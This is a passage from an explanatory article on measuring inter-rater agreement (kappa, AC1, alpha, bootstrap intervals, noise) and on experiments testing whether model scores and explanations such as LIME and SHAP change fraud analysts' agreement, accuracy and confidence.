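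Gwet attributes the problem to *P*ₑ, because Cohen's and Fleiss' formulas calculate chance agreement as if every decision might be a guess. If reviewers approve nearly every case because almost all are clearly honest, the formulas still count most of the matching approvals as agreement expected by chance. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people. Both say yes for 118 of them, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but the pooled coefficient is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94.

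The case for kappa starts with the seven people on whom the raters disagreed. One rater said no to two of them, and the other said no to the other five. If "no" means "this payment is fraud", the raters have shown no ability to agree on which payments are fraud, so an agreement of 0.94 seems misleadingly high.

The invented batches show the same thing. When one reviewer rejects a payment, the probability that a randomly chosen colleague also rejects it is 80% in the batch where half of the decisions are rejections, 50% where a fifth are, and zero where a tenth are. With two categories, Fleiss' kappa is this probability corrected for chance agreement. For the middle batch, it is (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.375. So kappa falls because one reviewer's rejection becomes a worse predictor of another's. The same happens with the two reviewers who are right 90% of the time. When fraud is one payment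 in a hundred, most of their rejections are false alarms, and each would reject only 17% of the payments that the other rejects.

Other measures of reliability also depend on the mix of cases. Bathroom scales that are out by up to two kilograms are good enough to rank a random group of adults, but not a group of jockeys, who all weigh about the same. The ICC also falls when the cases are alike, and Landis and Koch point out that kappa is directly analogous to it. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues answered objections like Gwet's by arguing that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the cases hardly differ. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* adds a practical reason to want this dependence. Misclassification weakens the associations that epidemiological studies find, such as between an exposure and a disease,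 and under certain circumstances kappa indicates by how much.

AC1 can also give reviewers credit for agreeing by chance. The two analysts who approve a random 80% of payments without reading them agree 68% of the time, and their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is (0.68 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 0.53. Gwet's model assumes that a reviewer who guesses is equally likely to approve or reject, whereas these analysts favor the usual answer. Guessing the usual answer is surely the bigger worry in a fraud team, since an analyst who is tired or unsure can approve and nearly always be right.

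AC1 also changes if someone adds an option that nobody uses. Adding an unused "escalate" button in the first batch raises *q* from 2 to 3, which lowers *P*ₑ from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises AC1 from 0.60 to 0.73, although the reviewers' 30 decisions are the same. Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.60. Hayes and Krippendorff object to an older coefficient, S, for the same reason.

So the two coefficients measure different things. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke (2023) for the similar view that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of fixing kappa. If the aim is to find out whether reviewers can pick out the same rare cases, a low kappa is the right result. But if two teams, or reviewers using two versions of a screen, reject at different rates, a difference in kappa is weak evidence that one group is more consistent. For example, if showing reviewers a score in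 an experiment made them reject a tenth of payments instead of half, kappa could fall from 0.60 to −0.11 with no change in how often they agree.

The practical remedy is to publish more than one number. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends specific agreement, which is calculated separately for positive and negative ratings. In the batch where a tenth of the decisions are rejections, specific agreement is 89% for approvals and 0% for rejections. A manager can learn more from those two figures than from a single score of 80%, −0.11 or 0.76.

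### How precise is the estimate?

A coefficient from a sample of cases would have been different with other cases. A common way to measure this uncertainty is the bootstrap. For the ten payments in the worked example:

1. Draw ten payments at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all three decisions on a payment together.
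2. Calculate kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

For the first batch, where kappa is 0.60, the interval runs from 0.15 to 1.00. The ten payments illustrate the calculation, but they are far too few to support conclusions about the reviewers. With 100 payments in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.72. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found through simulations that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of categories.

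Bootstrap intervals can be misleading when a category is rare. In the batch where a tenth of the decisions are rejections, the three reviewers never all rejected the same payment, so no resample can contain a payment that all three rejected. The interval, −0.25 to −0.03, looks precise and seems to show that the reviewers agree less often than chance would predict. However, a single payment rejected by all three in the next batch could make kappa positive.

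Gwet describes an alternative, the jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time and measures how much the coefficient changes. Both methods treat the reviewers as fixed, so the interval shows how these three people might agree on other payments. It may be much too narrow for predicting how three other people would agree.

Hayes and Krippendorff resample pairs of ratings instead of whole cases. In their example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political candidate on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. This method may give intervals that are too narrow, because pairs of ratings from the same article are not independent. Hayes and Krippendorff also use the resamples to estimate the probability that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum, which was about 1% for 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. They argue that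 this is more useful than the common test of whether agreement is better than chance, because data can pass that test and still be too unreliable to use.

Some published confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa are flawed for a different reason, which is that they use Fleiss's original variance formula. Gwet notes that this formula assumes reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance. It can be used to test that assumption, but not to build a confidence interval when reviewers agree more often than that.

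### What "moderate" and "substantial" mean

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually using Landis and Koch's scale, in which values up to 0.20 are "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch did not base these divisions on data or theory, and called them "clearly arbitrary". They offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis.

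The neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients (43%). Cohen's kappa for their table is 0.208, which rounds to 0.21 and so counts as "fair" agreement, though one fewer match would have lowered it to "slight".

The cutoffs for these labels vary between studies. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a study of a risk assessment tool in Dutch secure youth care, uses a stricter scale for both ICCs and Gwet's coefficients, on which 0.50 to 0.75 is "moderate" and only values above 0.90 are "excellent". A coefficient of 0.70 is therefore "moderate" on this scale, although it would be "substantial" on the more lenient one.

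The label given to a level of agreement can also depend on the coefficient used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1.

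How much agreement is enough depends on the consequences of disagreement. A kappa of 0.65 might be acceptable for sorting cases into queues, where a later reviewer can correct a mistake, but alarming for decisions about removing children from their homes.

### Choosing a coefficient

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as the most flexible measures for unordered categories. The other coefficients suit narrower kinds of data.

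| Data | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Two reviewers, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Several reviewers, the same number for each case, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Two reviewers, ordered categories | Weighted kappa |
| Several reviewers, ordered categories | Krippendorff's alpha for ranks, or AC2 |
| Missing ratings, or different numbers of reviewers for each case | Krippendorff's alpha |
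| Numerical ratings | ICC for absolute agreement |
| One category much more common than the rest | Fleiss' kappa and AC1, with percent agreement and specific agreement for each category |

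## How can a study show that the model changed agreement?

If reviewers who see a model's score have a kappa of 0.60, we need to know what their kappa would have been without the score to tell how much it changed agreement. Last year's kappa is a poor substitute because the cases and staff will have changed. Researchers instead have the same reviewers judge the same cases with and without the score, give separate groups different information, or ask each reviewer to decide before and after seeing the score.

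### The same reviewers, with and without the score

In a crossover study, each reviewer judges every case once with the model's score and once without it, in separate sessions, so differences in skill or case difficulty can't explain a change in agreement. But reviewers may have learned the task by the second session, grown tired of it, or remembered the cases.

Varying the order in which people work with and without the model removes most of the effect of learning and fatigue from the comparison. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. They randomly chose which students had a model's help in the first session and which had it in the second. If practice helps everyone equally, it improves performance by about the same amount with and without the model, so its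 effect cancels out when the two conditions are compared.

A fixed reading order doesn't protect against practice effects. The three radiologists in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* always read with computer marks first, so practice would have favoured the unaided readings. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), the model's prediction always came second, so practice would have favoured the readings made with it.

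To reduce the effect of memory, researchers leave a gap between sessions, called a washout period. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, tested 33 radiologists, typically about 35 hours after they had read ten chest X-rays. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of the patients who reappeared, but also 20% of patients they had never seen. The returning patients had new X-rays, so identical images might be easier to recognise. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, recommends a gap of at least four weeks, but many studies wait less. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, found a median gap of 14 days among radiology experiments that reported one. A very long gap is also a problem because reviewers' diagnostic criteria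 can change in the meantime, according to *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*.

Varying the order can't fully correct for memory of the score, because only reviewers who see the score first can remember it in the other session. They may recall that the model flagged a case and flag it again unaided, which makes the two conditions look more alike than they are. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the model's effect depended on the session, though 51 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

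### Separate groups

If one group sees scores and another doesn't, each reviewer judges each case only once, so memory is not a problem. But the groups may differ in skill or strictness. Random assignment makes large differences unlikely when there are hundreds of reviewers, but specialists are scarce. *Who Goes First?* (2022) split 19 radiologists into two groups balanced by experience and previous work labelling images. Even so, two unusually strict people in one group could noticeably change its agreement.

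Some trials randomise cases instead, so that the same judge sees a score for some defendants and not for others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this can give the wrong answer if judges' use of the score depends on how often they see it. In one of their models, the chance that a judge follows advice he or she would otherwise have rejected is

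baseline + *a* × share of past cases that came with a score.

With a baseline of 20% and *a* = 0.4, a judge who sees scores in half of the cases follows 40% of such advice, while one who always sees them follows 60%. The trial would then measure only two-thirds of the effect of full adoption. It would instead overstate the effect if judges stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, because a judge in the trial sees fewer warnings than under full adoption.

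As a remedy, Raji and Liu propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. Their evidence is mathematical analysis and simulations that assume these reactions, so it shows how a trial could give misleading results but not how often trials do.

### Decide, see the score, decide again

A reviewer can also record a decision, see the score immediately and then revise the decision. The two decisions come moments apart, so changes in mood or criteria between sessions don't matter. However, the reviewer also gets a second look at the case, which could itself change the decision. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, notes this problem in one part of a large radiology experiment, where 35 radiologists reviewed 50 cases without AI help and then reviewed the same cases with it.

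A study can separate the model's effect from the effect of a second look by including a control group that reviews its answers without seeing a score. In *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024), 643 people estimated the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates. People who reviewed them one by one without help changed 29% of them, but came no closer to each other. Those who also saw a model's estimate changed 67%, and on average moved about $122,000 closer to the average answer for each apartment.

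The FDA is also concerned that reviewers may flag less on the first reading because they know the model's output is coming, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. It suggests withholding the output for a random share of cases and telling reviewers which ones only after they have decided. Showing the score after a first reading also means the study measures its effect on reviewers who have already made a decision. A score shown from the start may influence reviewers more.

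### How many shared cases?

Measuring agreement requires at least two people to judge the same case. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each judged 30 of 480 prostate scans, apparently with no overlap. That works for measuring accuracy but leaves no pairs of decisions to compare. If every reviewer judges every case, every pair of reviewers can be compared on every case. The cases should also be the same with and without the score, because kappa changes with the mix of cases.

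For two reviewers, let *g* be the share of cases where the score turns disagreement into agreement, and *l* the share where it does the reverse. With *n* shared cases, the change in percent agreement is *g* − *l*, and its standard error is

√{[*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²] ÷ *n*}.

If agreement rises from 70% to 80%, with *g* = 20% and *l* = 10%, the results are as follows.

| | 20 shared cases | 200 shared cases |
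| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases that change to agreement | 4 | 40 |
| Cases that change to disagreement | 2 | 20 |
| Change in agreement | +10 points | +10 points |
| Standard error | 12 points | 3.8 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −14 to +34 points | +3 to +17 points |

With 20 cases, the study can't even show whether the score raised or lowered agreement. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. A third reviewer adds two more pairs per case, but because the pairs share members, this adds much less information than tripling the number of cases.

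### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A score may reduce some kinds of disagreement between reviewers and not others. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should ideally be identical. It recommends measuring noise with a noise audit, in which many professionals independently judge the same few cases, and which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. According to Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise*, executives at two financial firms expected their employees' valuations to differ by 5% to 10%, but the average gap between two employees was 48% of their mean valuation at one firm and 60% at the other.

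The book divides this variation into level noise, where some reviewers give higher ratings than others across the board, and pattern noise, where they differ over particular cases. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which is one person's variation from one time to another. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

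In this invented example, three analysts estimate the chance that each of three payments is fraudulent. Each figure is an analyst's average estimate over many readings of the same payment.

| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 | Analyst's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 24% | 54% | 36% |
| B | 24% | 36% | 66% | 42% |
| C | 36% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| Average | 30% | 36% | 60% | 42% |

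The analysts' averages differ from the overall average by −6, 0 and +6 points. The mean of the squared differences, 24, is the square of the level noise. Level noise alone would put A's rating of every payment 6 points below that payment's average and C's 6 points above. But A also rates payment 1 as riskier than payment 2, while B and C do the opposite. After subtracting each analyst's general tendency, differences of 6 points remain in six of the nine cells and none in the other three. These remaining differences are the stable part of pattern noise, and their mean square across all nine cells is also 24.

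An analyst's estimate might also be 4 points above or below the usual one on a given day, which adds occasion noise of 4² = 16. The total is 24 + 24 + 16 = 64, so system noise is 8 points.

If the analysts all see a score and move their estimates halfway towards it, every gap between them halves and noise falls from 8 points to 4, whether the score is right or wrong. But if the score for payment 1 is 60% and only C adopts it, the range of estimates for that payment widens from 24–36% to 24–60%.

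A score is most likely to reduce pattern noise, including occasion noise, because it gives everyone the same estimate of a case at any time of day. It can also reduce level noise if C's ratings are high because C overestimates how common fraud is, but it can't reduce differences in the analysts' thresholds for rejecting a payment. A score may also leave some pattern noise in place. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), a noise audit of research evaluation, found large variation between judges that often reflected systematic differences in how they weighted the evidence. Judges with settled views about what matters may well keep them after seeing a score.

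To measure occasion noise, a study must show the same reviewer the same case twice under the same conditions, which an ordinary crossover study doesn't do. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, and their two assessments correlated at only 0.61. Reviewers like these would change many decisions between sessions even if the model's score had no effect.

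### What a complete report contains

A reader needs the following to judge whether a score changed agreement, and whether the change was an improvement:

- inter-rater agreement with and without the score, on the same cases, with a confidence interval for the change
- each reviewer's agreement with the model in both conditions, since an average can hide one reviewer who always follows it and another who never does
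- accuracy in both conditions, and the reference standard used
- all of these separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong
- the order of the conditions and of the cases, and the length of any washout period.

Researchers often leave out basic facts about timing and order. Haygood and colleagues found at least one of these facts missing from the reports of 36 of the 68 experiments they examined in detail.

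Results need to be reported separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, partly because researchers often choose cases on which the model fails. Baltay and colleagues selected their X-rays so that the model was wrong on 30% of them by the original labels. If showing a score raises reviewers' accuracy by 10 points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 when the model is wrong, the average gain in such a study is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. In a workplace where the model is wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would give an average gain of 8.5 points. Readers can make this adjustment only if the study reports both effects.

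The split also depends on the reference standard. Measured against the original labels, the model's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered 23 of the 50 X-rays too ambiguous to diagnose. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's verdicts rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could explain. The panel members often disagreed before discussing the images (kappa was 0.38 for the yes-or-no diagnosis), so their verdicts are not clearly better than the original labels.

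### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Comparing a score alone with a score plus an explanation shows what adding the explanation does, but not why. Reviewers may learn something from the explanation's content, or the model may merely seem more credible because it comes with reasons. A placebo explanation can separate these effects because it looks like the real one but carries no information about the case. For example, it might show six features picked at random and coloured red or green.

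The idea comes from sham treatments in medicine, and some evidence indicates that sham AI affects people. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) used a non-functional assistant as a control condition. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants worked faster and better with a fake AI system, even after researchers told them it would perform poorly. Both papers tested sham systems, so they only suggest that a sham explanation might have a similar effect.

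The invented results below show how often reviewers follow the model in each arm of such a study.

| Reviewers see | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 80% | 40% |
| Score and meaningless explanation | 88% | 50% |
| Score and real explanation | 90% | 30% |

When the model is right, the real explanation adds 10 points, but the meaningless one adds 8. The content makes a difference mainly when the model is wrong, where it reduces the share of reviewers who follow the advice from 50% to 30%. A study that gives only correct advice would miss this effect. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared the same advice with and without marks on the image, but all of the advice was correct. It therefore can't show whether the marks would help doctors reject bad advice or make them more likely to accept it.

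If a study plants wrong advice from the model, the errors should go in both directions. If they are all overestimates, a reviewer who rates everything higher in the second session will seem to be following the model. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment with pathologists, included both overestimates and underestimates of the share of tumour cells in an image.

Placebos and planted errors can also change how reviewers treat the model. A reviewer who notices that an explanation is nonsense may stop trusting the score, which would make the real explanation look more useful than it is. Raji and Liu argue that reviewers who learn that the model was wrong may follow it less afterwards. The eye-tracking researchers used artificial marks with a chosen error rate and never told the radiologists whether their readings were correct, which limits this problem. Researchers also need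 to use old cases with known answers, because planted errors in live cases could harm patients or customers.

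## What happened when fraud analysts were shown scores and explanations?

In an experiment by Jesus and colleagues, fraud analysts agreed less often once they could see a model's score, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Kappa fell from 0.41 to −0.02, but the drop seems to depend on only about 20 payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues later ran a larger and more realistic experiment with the same three analysts. It reversed the earlier finding on accuracy but did not test the one on agreement.

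### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues used 1,300 payments from the retailer's review band in November 2019, resampled so that about half were fraudulent instead of the usual 15%. The analysts were all professionals who knew the review system well. They could approve or reject a payment but not escalate it.

The three analysts first reviewed 200 payments without a score, then another 200 with the score. Finally, they reviewed 900 payments with the score and an explanation, 300 each for LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP. At every stage, about 12.5% of the payments were reviewed by all three analysts.

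| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Average time | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 s | 76.7% | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 s | 63.3% | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 s | 84.6% | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 s | 69.2% | 0.30 |
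| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 s | 64.1% | 0.15 |

Seeing the score made the analysts about 25% faster, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. It also seemed to make them much less accurate, so that they did little better than a coin toss. The evidence for this drop in accuracy is weaker (p = 0.08) and is significant only at the researchers' 10% threshold. The analysts were more accurate with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but chance could explain all of those gains.

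Accuracy was low throughout because the analysts rejected only 19% to 25% of the payments when about half were fraudulent. They may have been expecting the usual fraud rate. Approving most payments also exaggerates the effect of the score, because it leads to more errors in a batch with more fraud. The published error rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the first stage and 104 among 196 in the second. If frauds and legitimate payments are weighted equally in both batches, accuracy falls from 60% in the first stage to 53% in the second, which is about a third less than the original drop.

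### How many payments produced the agreement result?

Jesus and colleagues do not say how many shared payments the analysts agreed on, but the published percentages are enough to work it out. With three reviewers and two options, a payment is either unanimous or split two to one, and a split leaves one matching pair out of three. If *u* is the share of unanimous payments, then

percent agreement = *u* + (1 − *u*) ÷ 3.

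Agreement of 76.67% therefore means that the analysts were unanimous on 65% of the shared payments, and 63.33% means that they were unanimous on 45%. The shared set should have held about 25 payments (12.5% of 200), which would make the difference about five payments. But 20 is the only number below 40 that reproduces both percentages. If the set held 20 payments, the analysts were unanimous on 13 without the score and on 9 with it, a difference of four.

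With so few payments, the 95% confidence interval for the change in percent agreement runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 7. The score may have reduced agreement, raised it slightly or had no effect.

The kappa of −0.02 comes from the same few decisions. Jesus and colleagues report that the analysts labelled 77% of the shared payments legitimate in that stage, which fits 46 of 60 decisions. Agreement expected by chance is then (46/60)² + (14/60)² = 64.2%, slightly more than the observed 63.3%, and kappa is

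(0.633 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) = −0.025.

The other 14 decisions were rejections. Each of the 11 split payments had at least one, leaving at most three others, so all three analysts rejected the same payment at most once. When one analyst rejected a payment, a given colleague also rejected it 21% of the time, slightly below the 23% rejection rate across all payments. The analysts showed no ability to pick out the same suspicious payments, but with so few rejections they had little chance to show it. Kappa would have been 0.15 if the two analysts who approved one of the split payments had rejected it instead, and 0.29 if this had happened with two split payments.

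Agreement looks better when measured with Gwet's AC1, which falls less than kappa when one answer is common. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses AC1 for this reason in a study where reviewers passed most of the data analyses they checked. For the fraud experiment, AC1 can be calculated from the published kappa and percent agreement. The counts of unanimous payments below are also inferred. For the explanations, they assume 39 shared payments each, the number closest to 12.5% of 300 that fits the published figures.

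| Analysts saw | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa, published | AC1, calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 13 of 20 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Data and score | 9 of 20 | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Data, score and LIME | 30 of 39 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 21 of 39 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 18 of 39 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

AC1 also falls when the score is shown, so the drop is not just an artifact of kappa. Jesus and colleagues conclude that all three explanations seemed to bring more consensus than the score alone. For SHAP, this is true when consensus is measured by kappa but not by AC1. The percentages of matching pairs, 64.1% and 63.3%, are nearly the same.

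The drop could also have come from a harder batch of payments in the second stage or a change in the analysts' habits, because each stage used different payments and the stages always came in the same order. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the small shared set and the high share of approvals explain the size of the drop. They still treat the result as disproving the idea that a score increases agreement, but 20 payments are too few to support that conclusion.

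### Why might LIME have produced the most agreement?

The evidence for LIME is somewhat stronger. Percent agreement was 21 points higher with LIME than with the score alone (95% interval about 4 to 38) and 21 points higher than with SHAP (about 7 to 34). These intervals are not adjusted for the number of possible comparisons among the five conditions, or for the different payments in each.

If the effect is real, one possible cause is that LIME's explanations hardly varied. Three people who repeatedly see the same few features may come to judge payments by them. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. SHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter 107, and TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3% of its explanations.

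The analysts may instead have stopped reading LIME's list and gone back to judging the data, because a list that barely changes from one payment to the next is little help in judging any of them. Agreement was not reliably different with LIME than with the data alone. The analysts' questionnaire answers fit this account a little better: compared with the other two methods, they were less likely to think that LIME helped them decide faster. But they took longest with LIME, which is odd if they were ignoring it.

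Whatever the cause, higher agreement did not come with higher accuracy. Agreement was highest with LIME and lowest with SHAP, but accuracy was 58.6% with LIME and 59.7% with SHAP. An experiment could distinguish between the two possible causes by showing the same six features for every payment. If agreement rose as much as it did with LIME, the content of LIME's explanations would not be the reason.

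### A more realistic repeat

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment was too different from the analysts' real job. They kept the same retailer, model and three analysts but used payments the analysts had not seen before, with the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could now escalate a payment, and they reviewed 500 payments in each condition.

The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One looked plausible but listed six features picked at random from those the model uses. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the seconds in the purchase time, the last two digits of the card, or whether the price contained a 4. Both marked each item red or green at random.

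The analysts again saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations. In the last stage, they saw the SHAP explanations first and the placebos last. Practice could therefore have affected the comparisons here too.

### Counting mistakes in money

Accuracy treats a $10 mistake like a $1,000 one and a lost sale like a theft. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that a set of decisions throws away. With the costs of mistakes given earlier,

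regret = (0.8 × value of honest payments rejected + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments).

The 4 in the denominator stands for the sale plus the customer's expected future business. Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 payments, eight honest and two fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 8 × $400 = $3,200. If the analyst rejects one honest payment and approves one fraud, the shop loses $80 + $300 = $380, and regret is $380 / $3,200 = 11.9%.

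The costs are partly guesswork. For example, Amarasinghe and colleagues had no data on how often a customer whose card fails tries another one. They therefore recalculated regret with a range of values, including costs of one to six times the payment for a missed fraud. No combination of values produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

| Analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Rejected | Escalated |
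| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

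Accuracy can be misleading here, as the LIME condition has the best accuracy in the table but the worst regret. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But approving everything would give a regret of about 13%, worse than the analysts' in any condition, if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value.

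LIME may not be the cause of the high regret among analysts who used it, because they probably had a harder batch of payments. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had decided the same payments alone. It was 16.4% on the payments that analysts saw with LIME and between 10.2% and 13.3% on those in the other conditions examined.

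### Where the time went

Showing the score cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51, but that average includes the ten-minute penalty for each escalation. If the researchers simply added the penalty to the analysts' own time, escalations account for about 35 seconds of the average without the score and 13 seconds with it. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved would then come from fewer escalations, and the analysts' own time per payment would fall only from about 44 seconds to 38.

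On the same assumption, analysts spent about 48 seconds on each payment with SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations, longer than with no help. In the published figures, SHAP added 16 seconds to the time with the score alone and TreeInterpreter added 14, and both differences were significant. LIME added 6 seconds, which was not a significant difference.

The experiment itself may have caused some of this delay. Interviews afterwards showed that at least some analysts had checked the values in the explanations against the payment data, which they might not do in a normal shift. They also saw SHAP explanations first, when explanations were new to them.

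The extra time brought the analysts no measurable benefit. Neither regret nor accuracy differed significantly between any explanation and the score alone, and the placebos gave similar results to the real explanations. Martin and colleagues found a possible reason by training models to detect fraud from what the analysts had seen. These models did about as well without the explanations as with them, so the explanations seem to have added little evidence about which payments were fraudulent. They could still have helped by directing analysts' attention to the right part of the page, but there was no sign of this in the results.

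### Why did the effect on accuracy reverse?

In the first experiment, showing the score lowered accuracy by 11 points, and in the second it raised accuracy by almost 6. The difference in fraud rates could explain this, because accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Readers can check by using the published error rates to recalculate each experiment's accuracy at the other's fraud rate, assuming that the analysts would have made each kind of mistake just as often as they did before.

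| Experiment | Share of fraud | Accuracy, data only | Accuracy, data and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| First | 15% | 77% | 72% |
| Second | 50% | 65% | 69% |
| Second | 15% | 77% | 82% |

Showing the score lowers accuracy at both fraud rates in the first experiment and raises it at both in the second, so the fraud rate's arithmetic effect on accuracy cannot explain the reversal. Either the analysts behaved differently or chance played a part.

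Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud did worse on a batch where half the payments were fraudulent. That could explain poor results in the first experiment generally, but it explains the effect of the score only if the mismatch did more harm when analysts could see the score, which nobody has tested. The new option to escalate doesn't help explain that effect either. The researchers counted every escalated payment as a correct decision, which favoured the data-only condition because analysts escalated more without the score.

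Chance is a more likely explanation for much of the reversal. The first experiment had about 200 payments in each of these two conditions, and part of its gap came from the uneven batches. The second had 500, so it should carry more weight. However, the analysts' improvement in the second experiment may be partly due to practice, since they always saw the data alone first.

The gain in the second experiment also came almost entirely from reducing one kind of mistake. With the score, analysts rejected 12% of honest payments instead of 18.7%, but they caught 49% of frauds either way. Rejecting an honest payment costs less than missing a fraud, so although accuracy rose by 6 points, regret fell by only 0.6 points, a drop that chance could explain.

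### More confidence without better decisions

After each decision in the second experiment, the analysts rated their confidence. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Explanations raised the share further, to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase for SHAP was not significant. The analysts also thought they had better information.

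Confidence tended to rise as the experiment went on, but practice is unlikely to explain this. The placebo explanations came last, and with them confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone. The analysts even rated their information as worse than when they had only the raw data, though that data was still on the screen. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this made no detectable difference to the quality of their decisions.

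*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, on five datasets about fraud, credit and other risks. It compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a feature when they treat that feature as unknown. No version reliably improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation, but three raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

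Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, meaning that people follow the model when they shouldn't. Their results make this a reasonable worry but don't demonstrate it, because people can feel surer of a decision without having changed it. To demonstrate automation bias, they would need to show that explanations led people to accept more of the model's mistakes.

All of these experiments used lists of features as explanations. Some newer systems have an LLM investigate the payment and write out its reasons. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes one, but its evaluation did not include fraud analysts, so it can't show whether written reasons would help them more than feature lists would.

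### Did the second experiment settle the question of agreement?

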